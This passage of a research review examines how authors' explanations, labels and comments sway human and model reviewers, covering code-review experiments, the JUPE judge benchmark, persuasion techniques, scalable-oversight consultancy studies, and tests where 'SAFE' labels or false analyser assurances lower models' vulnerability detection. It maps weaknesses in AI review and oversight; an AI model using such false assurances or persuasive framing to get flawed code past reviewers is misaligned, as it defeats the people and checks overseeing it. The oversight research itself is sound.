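Some of the shift may have been reasonable. Someone who is unsure how hard a piece of code is should give an expert system's rating some weight, and the experiment couldn't determine how much was too much. It also didn't directly test whether people miss defects, because the instructions described the code as "fully functioning and bug-free" and asked participants only to rate it.

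In another experiment, as Wyrich and colleagues summarise it, developers who modified an existing database query finished sooner than those who wrote one from scratch, but their queries were less accurate and they were more overconfident. Like an existing query and unlike a difficulty score, an author's rationale contains logic that a reviewer can adopt, mistakes included.

### A comment that points to a bug

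In *Primers or Reminders*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) asked 85 developers to each review one of two patches, and recorded the defects they found. Each patch had three planted bugs, two of them of the same type. Half the developers saw an earlier reviewer's comment pointing out one of those two. The researchers expected the comment to help developers find the other bug of that type and to make them miss the bug of a different type.

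In the first patch, the comment was about a null parameter. The program crashes if a caller passes no value where the code expects one, and reviewers seldom look for this because they assume the caller has checked. In the second patch, the comment was about a corner case, an unusual input for which the code returns the wrong answer.

| Bug that reviewers had to find | Found with comment | Found without comment | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
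|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 1, same type as in the comment | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) | 12.19 (2.19–67.94) |
| Patch 1, different type | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) | 0.43 (0.09–2.00) |
| Patch 2, same type as in the comment | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) | 1.77 (0.54–5.81) |
| Patch 2, different type | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) | 0.81 (0.25–2.64) |

Only the first result was statistically significant. Spadini and colleagues say reviewers were 12 times more likely to find the bug, but that figure is the increase in the odds. The share of reviewers who found it rose about fivefold. They conclude that comments remind reviewers of bugs they would otherwise overlook and don't distract them from the rest.

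The evidence that a comment works as a reminder is strong, but the evidence that it doesn't distract reviewers is much weaker. With both patches combined, 63% of developers who saw a comment found the bug of the other type, compared with 71% of those who didn't. The 95% interval for that difference runs from a fall of about 29 points to a rise of 11. Spadini and colleagues argue that even a much larger sample would have shown at most a trivial effect. That seems right for the second patch, but in the first, the drop from 82% to 67% would matter to a team if it were real.

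A reviewer's comment also differs from an author's account because it points out a problem. In the retry example, the author's mention of duplicates might remind the reviewer to check for them, or the assurance that the gateway ignores them might stop the reviewer from checking. Spadini's experiment supports the first possibility but didn't test the effect of an assurance.

Some developers who had missed a corner case said afterwards that they had assumed the tests covered all such cases, which hints that assurances can make reviewers less careful. The researchers had shown test code with every patch to make the review realistic, so they couldn't measure whether it had this effect. People's explanations of their own mistakes also aren't very reliable. Of the ten developers who saw the comment on the second patch and found the similar bug, half said the comment had influenced them extremely,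 yet it made no clear difference to how many people found that bug.

An author can also affect a review by suggesting what to read first. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) planted bugs in two files of a five-file code change and varied which of the two came first and which came last. One bug denied a discount to customers at membership level 2, who should have received 10% off according to the comment above the code. The 106 developers had 64% lower odds of finding this bug when its file came last. For example, if 60% would find it when its file came first, about 35% would find it when the file came last. The position of the other bug, a missing `break` statement, made no difference.

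The researchers suggest that when some parts of a change are more challenging than others, authors could use comments or the change description to tell reviewers where to start. This would help if the author knows where the risky code is, but an author who is wrong about that would direct reviewers to the faulty file last.

### Confirmation bias in testing and review

Developers who test their own code often try inputs they expect to work. A programmer who writes a payment retry loop might test it with a gateway that answers on the second attempt, but never with one that charges the card and then fails to answer. Researchers have studied this form of confirmation bias mostly in unit testing, where developers test small parts of a program. According to the literature review by Spadini and colleagues, no study had found that experience reduces the bias, but in some studies people trained in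 logical reasoning and hypothesis testing showed less of it. An author's claim that the loop is safe could also lead a reviewer to expect it to work, though those studies didn't test this.

Field observation shows that biases are common in software work but provides little evidence about review verdicts. *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (Alebachew and Brown, 2024) describes a study in which Chattopadhyay and colleagues watched ten developers at a startup for an hour each. The observers classified 953 of 2,084 actions (46%) as showing at least one of 28 biases. The share was 70% among actions that developers later undid or discarded. These figures cover all of the developers' work and depend on an observer's judgement of what counts as biased. An action may also look more biased once it has failed.

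Huang and colleagues got a cleaner result in an experiment that Alebachew and Brown also summarise. Participants judged the same pull requests, all written by people, under different author labels. They were more likely to reject a request labelled as the work of a woman or an automated bug-fixing program than one labelled as the work of a man. Participants said they hadn't considered gender, but they admitted distrusting machine-written code, saying it was too complex and harder to understand.

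People in this experiment judged the same work differently when the researchers changed who the author was, but the researchers did not vary what the author said. The label "automated program" made people stricter, so a person who reviews an agent's code may start out suspicious, which could offset a persuasive description. The study predates today's coding agents, and developers who now use them every day may react differently.

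*Towards debiasing code review support* (Jetzen, Devroey and colleagues, 2024) describes a guide that takes reviewers through the author's comments explaining the reasons for the changes before the review starts. The researchers designed it to stop mentally tired reviewers, for instance at the end of the working day, from skipping changes or whole files. In the first usability test, everyone used the guide and nobody skipped a change, but the researchers noted that it "could bias the reviewer's comment".

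In the second test, all the participants complained that they couldn't write comments while the guide was running. The researchers kept the restriction so that reviewers would follow the explanation to the end and understand the code as a whole. A reviewer who spots a problem halfway through therefore has to go through the rest of the author's explanation before recording it, which is close to the opposite of staged disclosure. Each of these tests had only three participants, and Jetzen and colleagues didn't measure how many defects they found, so this possible bias remains untested.

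### People who receive an explained answer

Research on AI advice comes closer to testing the effect of a rationale, because the explanation argues for a particular answer. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people solve problems with help from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The tasks were judging whether product reviews were positive or negative and answering questions from a law school admission test. Sometimes the system also explained its recommendation.

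People did better with the system's help, but the explanations didn't improve their performance further. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. Advocates of withholding the author's explanation expect the same effect in code review.

The effect could be smaller in code review than in these tasks, because a reviewer can run the code, while someone judging a product review has only the text and their own opinion. But it could also be larger, because checking a large change takes far longer than rereading a short question, which gives the reviewer more reason to rely on the explanation.

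### From people to models

Some of this evidence applies whether or not models respond as people do, because people often make the final decision about code that models write and review. A person who reads an agent's description before approving its work is the kind of reader these experiments studied.

Applying the results to a reviewer model is riskier. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that people miss bugs in later files because their attention fades and their working memory fills up. A model doesn't get tired in this way, although a long context can cause other problems. People may also not want to offend colleagues they know, while a model might defer to an author for a different reason, such as training that rewards agreement. Similar behaviour in people and models would therefore not show that they had the same bias, and we can't use the size of an effect in people to predict its size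 in a model.

The Cisco finding is especially hard to apply to models. SmartBear's explanation is that annotated code had fewer defects because writing the comments made people reread their work. A model can write a page of explanation in seconds without checking the code again.

The human studies are more useful for deciding what to measure. The students whose ratings shifted by more than a standard deviation apparently answered just as many questions correctly, so an experiment that asked a model only for a quality score could exaggerate the harm. The developers' reports of being influenced didn't match their results, which is a reason not to rely on a model's own account of why it accepted a patch.

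Models are also easier to test than people. A model can review the same patch with and without the author's comments, using a new session each time so that it doesn't remember the first review. A developer would remember the patch, so researchers have to compare different people, which is partly why Spadini's intervals are so wide with 85 participants.

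## Whether plausible explanations make model judges accept wrong answers

Cai and colleagues ran this kind of test on models, using questions about images instead of code. On average, their judges accepted more wrong answers when the answers came with a plausible explanation. They also accepted more right answers, and their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones did not clearly change.

### One answer, several explanations

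In the JUPE benchmark, a judge model rates a candidate answer as definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct. The first two ratings count as rejections. The judge never sees the official answer, and only the explanation varies.

The 180 questions in the main set are about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models report things that aren't there. Cai and colleagues removed any question that GPT-5.4 got wrong, so a strong model could answer all the rest. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, then supplied the candidate answers and got just over half of them wrong.

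The same small model wrote the explanations. In the examples below, the question is which country on a chart had the second-lowest GDP per person in 2016, and the candidate answer is Ethiopia.

| Explanation | How the researchers obtained it | Example, in short |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | The model wrote it together with the answer | Pakistan's line ends lowest and Ethiopia's is just above it |
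| Plain justification | The model explained the answer afterwards | Ethiopia's line is second from the bottom at the right edge |
| Persuasion | The model rewrote the trace using one of 41 techniques | The same reading, presented as the one everybody would agree on |
| Empty | A fixed text that suits any picture | Several visual elements stand out and lead to a reasonable conclusion |
| Mismatched | A trace from another question of the same type | Tajikistan's share of disease burden rose by half a point |

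The 14 judges were six proprietary models from OpenAI and Google and eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters.

### A lower bar for right and wrong answers

The table shows averages over all 14 judges. The last two columns give the changes in the criterion (c) and discriminability (d′) relative to the condition without an explanation. A negative change in c means that judges became more inclined to accept answers.

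| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Change in c | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | | |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Reasoning trace | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasion | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Empty | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Mismatched | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

Judges rejected wrong answers less often when they saw an explanation. The rejection rate fell by 12.7 points with a plain justification and by 13.8 points with a reasoning trace. In a set of 96 wrong and 84 right answers, a plain justification led the average judge to accept about 12 more wrong answers and 9 more right ones. The additional right answers accepted nearly offset the additional wrong ones, so accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58.3% to between 56% and 57%. One judge, Gemma 3 27B, became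 more accurate while rejecting fewer wrong answers.

The explanations also changed verdicts that had seemed firm. When a plausible explanation was added, judges accepted 36–39% of the wrong answers they had previously called "definitely incorrect". They also accepted 10% of these answers when the added text was empty, so noise explains a minority of the reversals. Cai and colleagues call the effect of the explanations "plausibility capture".

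The shift in the criterion is well established, since it appeared in 12 of the 14 judges. It's less certain that discriminability stayed the same, because the 95% interval for the change in d′ with plain justifications runs from −0.16 to +0.26. Without explanations, the judges' average d′, calculated from the published rates, was only about 0.6, so the data are consistent with a loss of about a quarter as well as with a gain.

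A d′ of 0.6 also means the judges could barely do the task. Models that can't read a chart may have little to rely on but the text, which would make the result less relevant to a capable reviewer. Two further tests address this.

A model deliberately invented wrong answers to the 70 easy questions. The judges answered 93% of these questions correctly when asked directly. They rejected 84% of the invented answers when these came without an explanation, but only 77% when they came with a persuasive one. Knowing the answer helped the judges but did not fully protect them from persuasion. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered all of these questions correctly, yet its rejection rate still fell by 6 points.

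The other test, the grounding set, uses 120 questions about objects in everyday scenes, each with one right and one wrong candidate answer. Without explanations, the 12 judges tested on it rejected 73.0% of wrong answers and 13.7% of right ones, which is much better than the results on the main set. Plain justifications lowered those rates to 57.5% and 4.0%. The rate for wrong answers fell by 15.5 points, more than on the main set, so explanations also affect judges that aren't close to guessing.

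The grounding set also reduces the risk that wrong answer keys distort the results, because the researchers checked every candidate answer in it by hand. In a sample from JUPE, human annotators judged about 7% of the official answers to be wrong. When the official answer is wrong, a judge that accepts a correct answer appears to have been misled by the explanation.

### What the controls rule out

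Empty explanations made the judges slightly stricter, so extra text alone doesn't make them more lenient. With mismatched explanations, the judges on average rejected more than half of the right answers. The content of the explanations evidently affected their verdicts, and a bad explanation made them less likely to accept an answer even when the image showed that it was right. Explanations made the judges more lenient only when they supported the particular answer they came with.

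Some of that influence could be legitimate if explanations of right answers were better than those of wrong ones. The blank-image test by Cai and colleagues is relevant here because it left 11 of the judges with only the text to rely on.

| What the 11 judges saw | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank image, no explanation | 59.9% | 54.3% | 5.6 points |
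| Blank image, plain justification | 37.1% | 29.6% | 7.5 points |
| Real image, no explanation | 42.6% | 25.9% | 16.7 points |
| Real image, plain justification | 25.7% | 12.8% | 12.9 points |

The justifications made the judges far more willing to accept both right and wrong answers but barely helped them tell the two apart, widening the difference by only two points. This comes close to rationale-induced anchoring. A judge with the real image could have got more from a justification by checking it against the image, but the last two rows show no sign that these judges did.

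### Deliberate persuasion

In this experiment, explanations written to persuade lowered rejection of wrong answers by 12.5 points, about the same as plain justifications did.

The 41 techniques included expert endorsement, flattery, time pressure and threats. Three models rated each text from 1 to 5 for how much rhetoric it contained. The techniques averaged between 1.8 and 3.0, compared with 1.5 for ordinary explanations, but techniques with more rhetoric were no more effective. When the writer could see the image, threats were the most effective technique, lowering rejection by 15.2 points. Packing in information was nearly as effective, at 14.4 points, and appeals to positive emotion were the least effective, at 9.1.

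Under their instructions, the persuaders had to preserve the original evidence and couldn't invent visual details, so they could change little besides the wording. An author that made up test results might well be more persuasive. Still, the comparison shows that an honest author with no wish to persuade can have as much influence as one using rhetorical tricks.

Research on AI oversight had already found that an adviser who argues for a wrong answer can mislead judges. Michael and colleagues introduced a set-up called consultancy in 2023, in which a judge hears one adviser argue for an answer that is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges did worse after consultancy than after a debate between two opposing advisers. *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight* (2025) reports that in one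 of the 2024 experiments, judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that GPT-4o and a small Qwen model judged claims about Covid and the climate better after hearing a correct adviser, but much worse after hearing a wrong one. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), a single adviser did not improve accuracy (51.25% before and 48.75% after).

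*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) argues that consultancy can look artificially weak when an adviser has to defend an answer it wouldn't endorse. JUPE's main set largely avoids this problem because its wrong answers are ones GPT-5.4 mini actually gave.

### The judges that resisted

Two judges rejected more wrong answers in the main set when they saw a plausible explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejection rate rose from 61.5% to between 63% and 68%, and GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 28.1% to between 34% and 39%.

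Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to make little use of explanations. Its criterion moved slightly towards rejection, and by the same amount whether the text supported the answer or was empty. It also reacted less than any other judge to mismatched explanations. It was the best judge in the study, with a d′ of about 1.6 when no explanation was given.

GPT-5.6 Luna behaved differently. Without explanations, it did little better than guessing, rejecting 28.1% of wrong answers and 22.6% of right ones. It got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when it saw any of the plausible explanations, but also when it saw the empty one, so the content of the explanations can't account for all of the improvement.

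On the grounding set, where Luna was a much better judge, it behaved more like the others. With a plain justification, its rejection rate fell from 14.2% to 7.5% for right answers and from 75.0% to 70.8% for wrong answers, a small change of 5 answers out of 120. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 2 fewer of the 120 wrong answers with plain justifications and no fewer with persuasive ones, so it remains the only judge in the study on which explanations had almost no effect.

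Stronger judges were generally less affected. The open models lost about 20 points on both sets, while GPT-5.4 lost 8 on the main set and 4 on the grounding set. The proprietary judges ran at their lowest reasoning setting, so a strong reviewer at a higher setting may be less susceptible than the averages suggest, although the study didn't test this directly.

In the nearest test, Cai and colleagues asked six of the open models to reason step by step before giving a verdict, and converted the four labels into scores from 0 to 100. Explanations raised the average score of wrong answers by 10 to 12 points when the judges reasoned first, compared with about 14 when they answered immediately. Reasoning reduced the effect only slightly in these models, but the test included no model larger than 32 billion parameters.

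### How a bad step gets through

JUPE shows that explanations change verdicts but reveals little about how a judge comes to accept a bad explanation. Two studies looked at judges that had to assess the reasoning itself.

*C²-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) started with 450 mathematics solutions in which human annotators had approved every step. In each solution, a model rewrote a middle step so that it sounded plausible but no longer followed from what came before. The judges read the solution up to that point and said whether the step followed. They also judged the original steps. The values of d′ and c below are calculated from the published rates.

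| Judge | Broken steps rejected | Sound steps rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 2.15 | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 2.15 | 0.54 |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 2.66 | 0.07 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most broken steps, but it was no better than GPT-4.1 at telling broken steps from sound ones. It was just stricter.

The broken steps that o4-mini accepted had fewer mathematical symbols and more phrases such as "let", "cancel" and "just need" than the ones it caught. An equation is easier to check against the earlier lines than a sentence that sounds like ordinary procedure. When o4-mini wrongly accepted a step, it tended to write that the step "directly follows" or was "a valid next step". Mittal and Arike take this as a sign that the judge relied on plausibility instead of checking. They may be right, but a judge that had checked and made a mistake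 would probably use the same words.

The judges were also too generous towards reasoning with gaps. Mittal and Arike deleted some of the middle steps and asked the judges to score completeness from 0 to 4. With 70% of those steps gone, the judges gave average scores of 2.9 to 3.3, while the reference score was 2.2. GPT-4.1 set the reference score after seeing the deleted steps, so it is another model's opinion and not a firm standard. But all three judges scored above the reference, including GPT-4.1 when it couldn't see what was missing.

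One possible reason is that judges supply missing steps themselves. In *LogicGraph*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models prove conclusions from a list of facts and rules. In one proof, a model concluded that something was "controlled" because it was operational and had dispensers. The puzzle contained a rule linking these facts to the conclusion, but the proof never cited it. A theorem prover, a program that checks formal logic, rejected the step, but the model judges accepted it. Wu and colleagues argue that the judges had silently supplied the missing rule.

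In the retry example, the author might write, "Every order has its own number, and the gateway drops repeated keys, so nobody can pay twice." This leaves out the claim that the code sends the order number as the key. A reviewer familiar with payment systems could easily assume this without noticing. The rule that the judges added in the puzzle was true, but this assumption may be false, in which case the reviewer would overlook the missing key it should have found.

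Wu and colleagues don't say how often judges fill gaps in this way. They also describe the opposite mistake, in which a model judge rejected a valid step because it combined several inferences. Model judges agreed with human annotators on 71–84% of complete proofs, even though they had reference answers. A system that translated each step into formal logic for the theorem prover agreed on about 95%. Both kinds of mistake contribute to this difference.

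### From pictures to code

The effect may be smaller in code review than in JUPE. A judge that looks at a chart has to read values from an image, and Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which such models relied too heavily on language. A code reviewer gets both the evidence and the explanation as text. Code is also full of exact symbols, which helped o4-mini catch broken steps in Mittal and Arike's tests, though they didn't test code. Most importantly, a code reviewer can often run the program, whereas JUPE's judges could only look at the picture again.

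Explanations probably sway a reviewer less when it can check more of the work. In the blank-image test, a plain justification lowered judges' rejection of wrong answers by 23 points when they couldn't see the image and by 17 when they could. By analogy, a reviewer that sees only the diff might rely more on the author's description than one that can search the repository.

An author can also point a reviewer to particular evidence, for instance by naming a file. Cai and colleagues tried something similar on the grounding set by drawing a red box around the object named in the candidate answer. The boxed object was really there, but for wrong answers it was the wrong object. Adding the box to a plain justification lowered rejection of wrong answers from 57.5% to 50.3% and hardly changed rejection of right answers. If code reviewers respond the same way, "see client.py" could make a false claim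 more convincing to a reviewer that opens the file and finds some code about keys but doesn't check whether the retry loop uses that code.

Explanations had a larger effect on the six open models when Cai and colleagues merged each answer and its explanation into a single response, raising the scores of wrong answers by 20 to 23 points instead of about 14. Code comments are part of the diff, unlike a pull request description, so a reassuring comment directly above the retry loop may have more influence than the same sentence in the description.

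Even the direction of the effect could differ in code. In Chen and colleagues' text-only restaurant experiment, detailed accounts led to more false rejections. Perhaps those reviewers couldn't connect the account to the unlabelled excerpts and counted this against the recommendation, much as JUPE's judges did with mismatched explanations. A pull request description that doesn't seem to match the diff could likewise make a reviewer reject sound code.

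## Whether descriptions and labels change what models find in code

Most experiments on code have tested whether a model's verdict changes when a program comes with a label or a short assertion, such as its author's job title or the words "correct code". These are simpler than JUPE's explanations.

### Authors, tasks and earlier verdicts

Shahriar and colleagues asked eight models whether functions contained a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. For C and C++, they used 435 pairs from the PrimeVul dataset, each consisting of a vulnerable function and its repaired version. They also used 970 Python and 1,242 Java functions, all vulnerable. They kept the code the same and varied the text above it in six ways, each with a reassuring and an alarming version.

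| What varied | Reassuring version | Alarming version |
|---|---|---|
| Author's security record | Principal security engineer, formerly at Google's Project Zero | Newly hired junior developer |
| Author's efficiency record | Long-time contributor with thousands of merged patches | First-time contributor with one rejected contribution |
| Consequences | Recognising safe code prevents needless delays | Missing vulnerable code can cause a breach |
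| Task | Verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines | Identify potential violations of them |
| Earlier verdict | An automated analysis marked the code SAFE | It marked the code VULNERABLE |
| Earlier checks | The code passed the security checks | It did not pass |

The next table shows how many more of the vulnerable C and C++ functions each model flagged with the alarming version than with the reassuring one, in percentage points. A negative number means the model flagged more functions with the reassuring version.

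| Model | Security record | Efficiency record | Consequences | Task | Earlier verdict | Earlier checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 4 | 13 | 21 | 36 | 15 | 9 | 10 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 18 | 46 | 35 | 30 | 41 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 17 | 17 | 20 | 22 | 25 | 17 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 22 | 11 | 26 | 30 | 28 | 10 |
| Mistral 3 | 24 | 26 | 30 | 26 | −9 | 22 |
| GPT 5.2 | −4 | 1 | 21 | 11 | −9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | 0 | 14 | 17 | 28 | 10 |
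| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 0 | 20 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Average size | 13 | 15 | 25 | 20 | 19 | 12 |

Across the three languages, 133 of the 144 differences were statistically significant. Shahriar and colleagues summarise the effects as 33.2% for framing (consequences and task), 23.5% for earlier verdicts and checks, and 18.4% for authors. These percentages are relative to the share of vulnerable functions each model flagged with a neutral prompt, so a fall from 40% to 30% counts as 25%.

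Framing had the largest effect, but the framing text would normally come from whoever writes the reviewer's instructions, not from the author of the code. It is also the hardest effect to call a bias, because the sentence about delays presents false alarms as harmful, which gives the reviewer a reason to flag less. Still, that sentence lowered detection by a striking 25 points on average compared with the neutral prompt, while the warning about a breach made almost no difference.

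On C and C++ code, author labels had large effects on the five open models and small ones on the three proprietary models. LLaMA 3.3 changed most when the label described the author's record on efficiency, which has little bearing on security. A label can change individual results even when its average effect is near zero. With the security labels, Claude missed 12 vulnerabilities only when the author was labeled a senior engineer and 15 only when the author was labeled a junior developer. Some of these changes may be noise, but real ones would also cancel out in the average.

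Detection also depended on how explicitly the text called the code safe. Compared with the neutral prompt, the word "SAFE" lowered detection by 18 points in Qwen3 Coder and 12 in Claude, while a statement that the code had passed its checks lowered it by 5 and 2 points respectively.

Author labels changed detection by 17 points on average for flaws that require a reviewer to follow values or program state through a function, and by 9 points for flaws with a recognisable pattern. The double charge in the shop's retry loop is the first kind of flaw, because no single line looks wrong.

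### More flags, but not better ones

Added text that made a model flag more vulnerable functions also made it flag more repaired ones. Across the 48 combinations of model and text, each extra percentage point of correct flags came with about one extra point of false flags. The published rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 illustrate how this affects the criterion and discriminability.

| Earlier verdict shown | Vulnerable functions flagged | Repaired functions flagged | d′ | c |
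|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 61.2% | 51.3% | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| None | 73.1% | 63.5% | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| VULNERABLE | 89.2% | 83.7% | 0.26 | 1.11 |

The label moved Claude's criterion by almost one standard deviation but did not change d′. Shahriar and colleagues compare this to turning a volume knob.

But a d′ of 0.27 is very low, and other models did worse. With the neutral prompt, LLaMA 4 flagged 91.3% of vulnerable functions and 90.8% of repaired ones. A model that can hardly tell the two apart has little discriminability to lose, so these results can't show whether labels would reduce it in a more capable reviewer. The test conditions may have contributed to the poor performance. Models had to reply in a fixed format, with no text before it and at most ten words of explanation, and they saw single functions without the surrounding repository.

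Some of the influence could also be legitimate. A reviewer that can't decide from the code should give an automated analysis some weight, and it would then flag more functions, both flawed and repaired. Shahriar and colleagues are therefore too strict in arguing that a model using the label sensibly would inspect the code more closely and so wouldn't flag more repaired functions.

Their reading of individual answers is better evidence of a problem. GPT 5.2 flagged nine vulnerable functions only when the author was the senior engineer. It identified the actual flaw in two, was partly right about two more, and was wrong about the other five. One function crashes if its input contains two attributes with the same name, but GPT 5.2 reported a dangling pointer (a reference to memory that is no longer valid), which the function didn't have.

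### The words "correct code"

An earlier experiment provides clearer evidence on how well judges can tell correct code from incorrect code, because its judges could do the task reasonably well. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used 200 problems from a beginners' programming contest for each of five languages. Each problem had one correct and one incorrect solution. They removed all comments from the solutions, then added misleading ones. The judges saw the problem and the code and reasoned step by step before answering.

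The simplest comment was "correct code". The table shows its effect on Python solutions, with d′ and c calculated from the published rates.

| Judge | Incorrect solutions rejected | Correct solutions rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.1% → 51.0% | 15.3% → 7.8% | 1.36 → 1.44 | −0.34 → −0.70 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63.5% → 51.8% | 20.3% → 11.9% | 1.18 → 1.23 | −0.24 → −0.57 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.7% → 65.3% | 35.8% → 17.2% | 1.23 → 1.34 | 0.25 → −0.28 |
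| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 83.5% → 58.1% | 51.0% → 16.7% | 0.95 → 1.17 | 0.50 → −0.38 |

All four judges became more likely to accept both correct and incorrect solutions. None became worse at telling them apart, and the small rises in d′ are within the margin of error (each value has a standard error of about 0.14). LLaMA became more accurate overall because it had been rejecting half of the correct solutions. This is the pattern Shahriar and colleagues describe, but here the judges already had some ability to tell correct from incorrect solutions, so that ability could have declined.

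Claims of expertise had a much smaller effect. A comment suggesting that an expert had written the code lowered GPT-4o's rejection of incorrect solutions by only 1 to 4 points, depending on the language. Admissions of inexperience, such as "I'm new to coding", had a larger effect, changing accuracy by 5.6 points on average, nearly always because the judge became more likely to reject solutions.

Comments that described the wrong task were the most damaging to correct code. Moon and colleagues had a model write two or three lines that misdescribed what the code did, and GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Python solutions fell from 84.7% to 60.5%. JUPE's judges reacted the same way to mismatched explanations. An author who changes code but forgets to update a comment could therefore cause a false rejection. The larger model was no safer, as the misdescriptions changed GPT-4o's accuracy by 20.8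 points on average and the smaller GPT-4o mini's by 16.1.

### Claims that a reviewer can check

A reviewer can use the code to check a claim that line 12 tests whether an index is negative, but not to check a job title. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) studied claims that a reviewer can check against the code. They built a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it, and applied it to vulnerable and repaired functions from PrimeVul. For each risky operation, such as reading from an array, the analyser lists the conditions that the function guarantees and those it doesn't. A model then read the function and the analyser's notes, reasoned step by step and gave a verdict.

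Liu and Gao falsified the notes in two ways. A false assurance claimed that a vulnerable function contained the check it was missing. For example, one note said that line 12 checked an index, but line 12 was only `return -1;`. A false alarm claimed that a repaired function was missing a check it contained. The model could refute most of these notes by reading the function. Liu and Gao compared each false note with a true note about the same operations, so the difference in verdicts reflects what the notes claimed, not just their presence.

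| Model | Vulnerable functions flagged: true notes → false assurance | Repaired functions cleared: true notes → false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% → 64% | 67% → 79% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% → 90% | 37% → 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% → 83% | 29% → 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% → 87% | 31% → 39% |

The false assurances significantly lowered detection in deepseek-chat. The drop in deepseek-v4-pro was slightly larger but comes from only 29 functions. The false alarms didn't lower accuracy in any of the four models and significantly raised it in two. Apparently the alarm led the model to look for the missing check, which it then found.

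Accuracy is a poor measure of deference for a model that flags almost everything, because a false alarm can't push it much further. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

asymmetry = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)] − [P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)]

The first bracket covers vulnerable functions and the second covers repaired ones. If notes only made a model more or less likely to flag code in general, the two brackets would be about equal and the asymmetry would be near zero.

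They chose this measure after seeing the first four models' results, so they wrote down their prediction and planned analysis before testing seven more. In the new models, false assurances moved verdicts 11 points towards "safe", and false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". The average asymmetry was 0.16 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.24), and it was positive in six of the seven. False assurances significantly lowered detection in four of the new models, by 13 to 19 points. No false alarm significantly lowered accuracy in any of the 11 configurations.

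The models' written answers suggest a reason. deepseek-chat disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%. When Liu and Gao asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it could usually detect a false assurance but often didn't verify the claim unless asked. Finding a check in the code may still be a little easier than establishing that one is missing. The model refuted every false claim for 48 of 57 repaired functions but only 36 of the 57 vulnerable ones. qwen-plus was an exception, disputing false assurances more often than false alarms.

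This qualifies the volume-knob account. In most models, a label shifts the verdict in whichever direction it points, but a specific claim has more influence when it gives the reviewer a reason to stop looking. "The gateway ignores duplicates" gives such a reason. "I haven't tested a new order after a failure" is closer to a warning, so a reviewer that behaved like these models would be more likely to investigate it.

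The prompt told the models that the analysis was "exact for this function's code", and nobody normally gives that assurance about a pull request description. Models might therefore accept an author's claims less readily than they accepted the analyser's.

False assurances look more harmful when compared with true notes than with no notes, and the second comparison is the relevant one for a team deciding whether to show notes at all. A true note about a vulnerable function often points towards the missing check. Such notes raised deepseek-chat's detection by about 6 points compared with no notes, though this gain was not significant. Roughly half of the 11-point drop between true notes and false assurances may therefore come from losing that pointer.

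The effect also varied between samples. On 300 new pairs, deepseek-chat's drop shrank to 6 points and was no longer significant, while qwen-plus, which had seemed unaffected, dropped 11 points. When Liu and Gao pooled all their samples, both models dropped 8 points, which is probably a better estimate than the figure from any one sample.

### A benchmark in which comments had no clear effect

Liu and Gao also cite contrary evidence from a 2026 benchmark of 100 code samples, in which misleading comments had no significant effect on frontier models' ability to find vulnerabilities. This result could differ from the other findings because the models were stronger, the task was different or the sample was small.

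Stronger models explain part of the difference. Moon's judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and the words "correct code" may sway newer models less. In Shahriar's experiment, the author labels moved the three proprietary models by less than 5 points on C and C++ code, which fits the null result. The Java results fit less well, since Claude's detection rate was about 10 points higher when the author was the senior engineer. Model generation can't explain the whole difference, because the word "SAFE" still lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection by 12 points, and false assurances misled several of Liu and Gao's models from 2026.

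Differences in the task, particularly the type of flaw, could also matter. If many of the 100 samples contained familiar flaws, such as database queries built directly from user input, a capable model could recognise them whatever the comment said. Shahriar's results support this, since author labels and earlier verdicts had less effect on judgements of flaws with a recognisable pattern. Placing a claim in a comment doesn't make it harmless, because Moon and colleagues used comments too.

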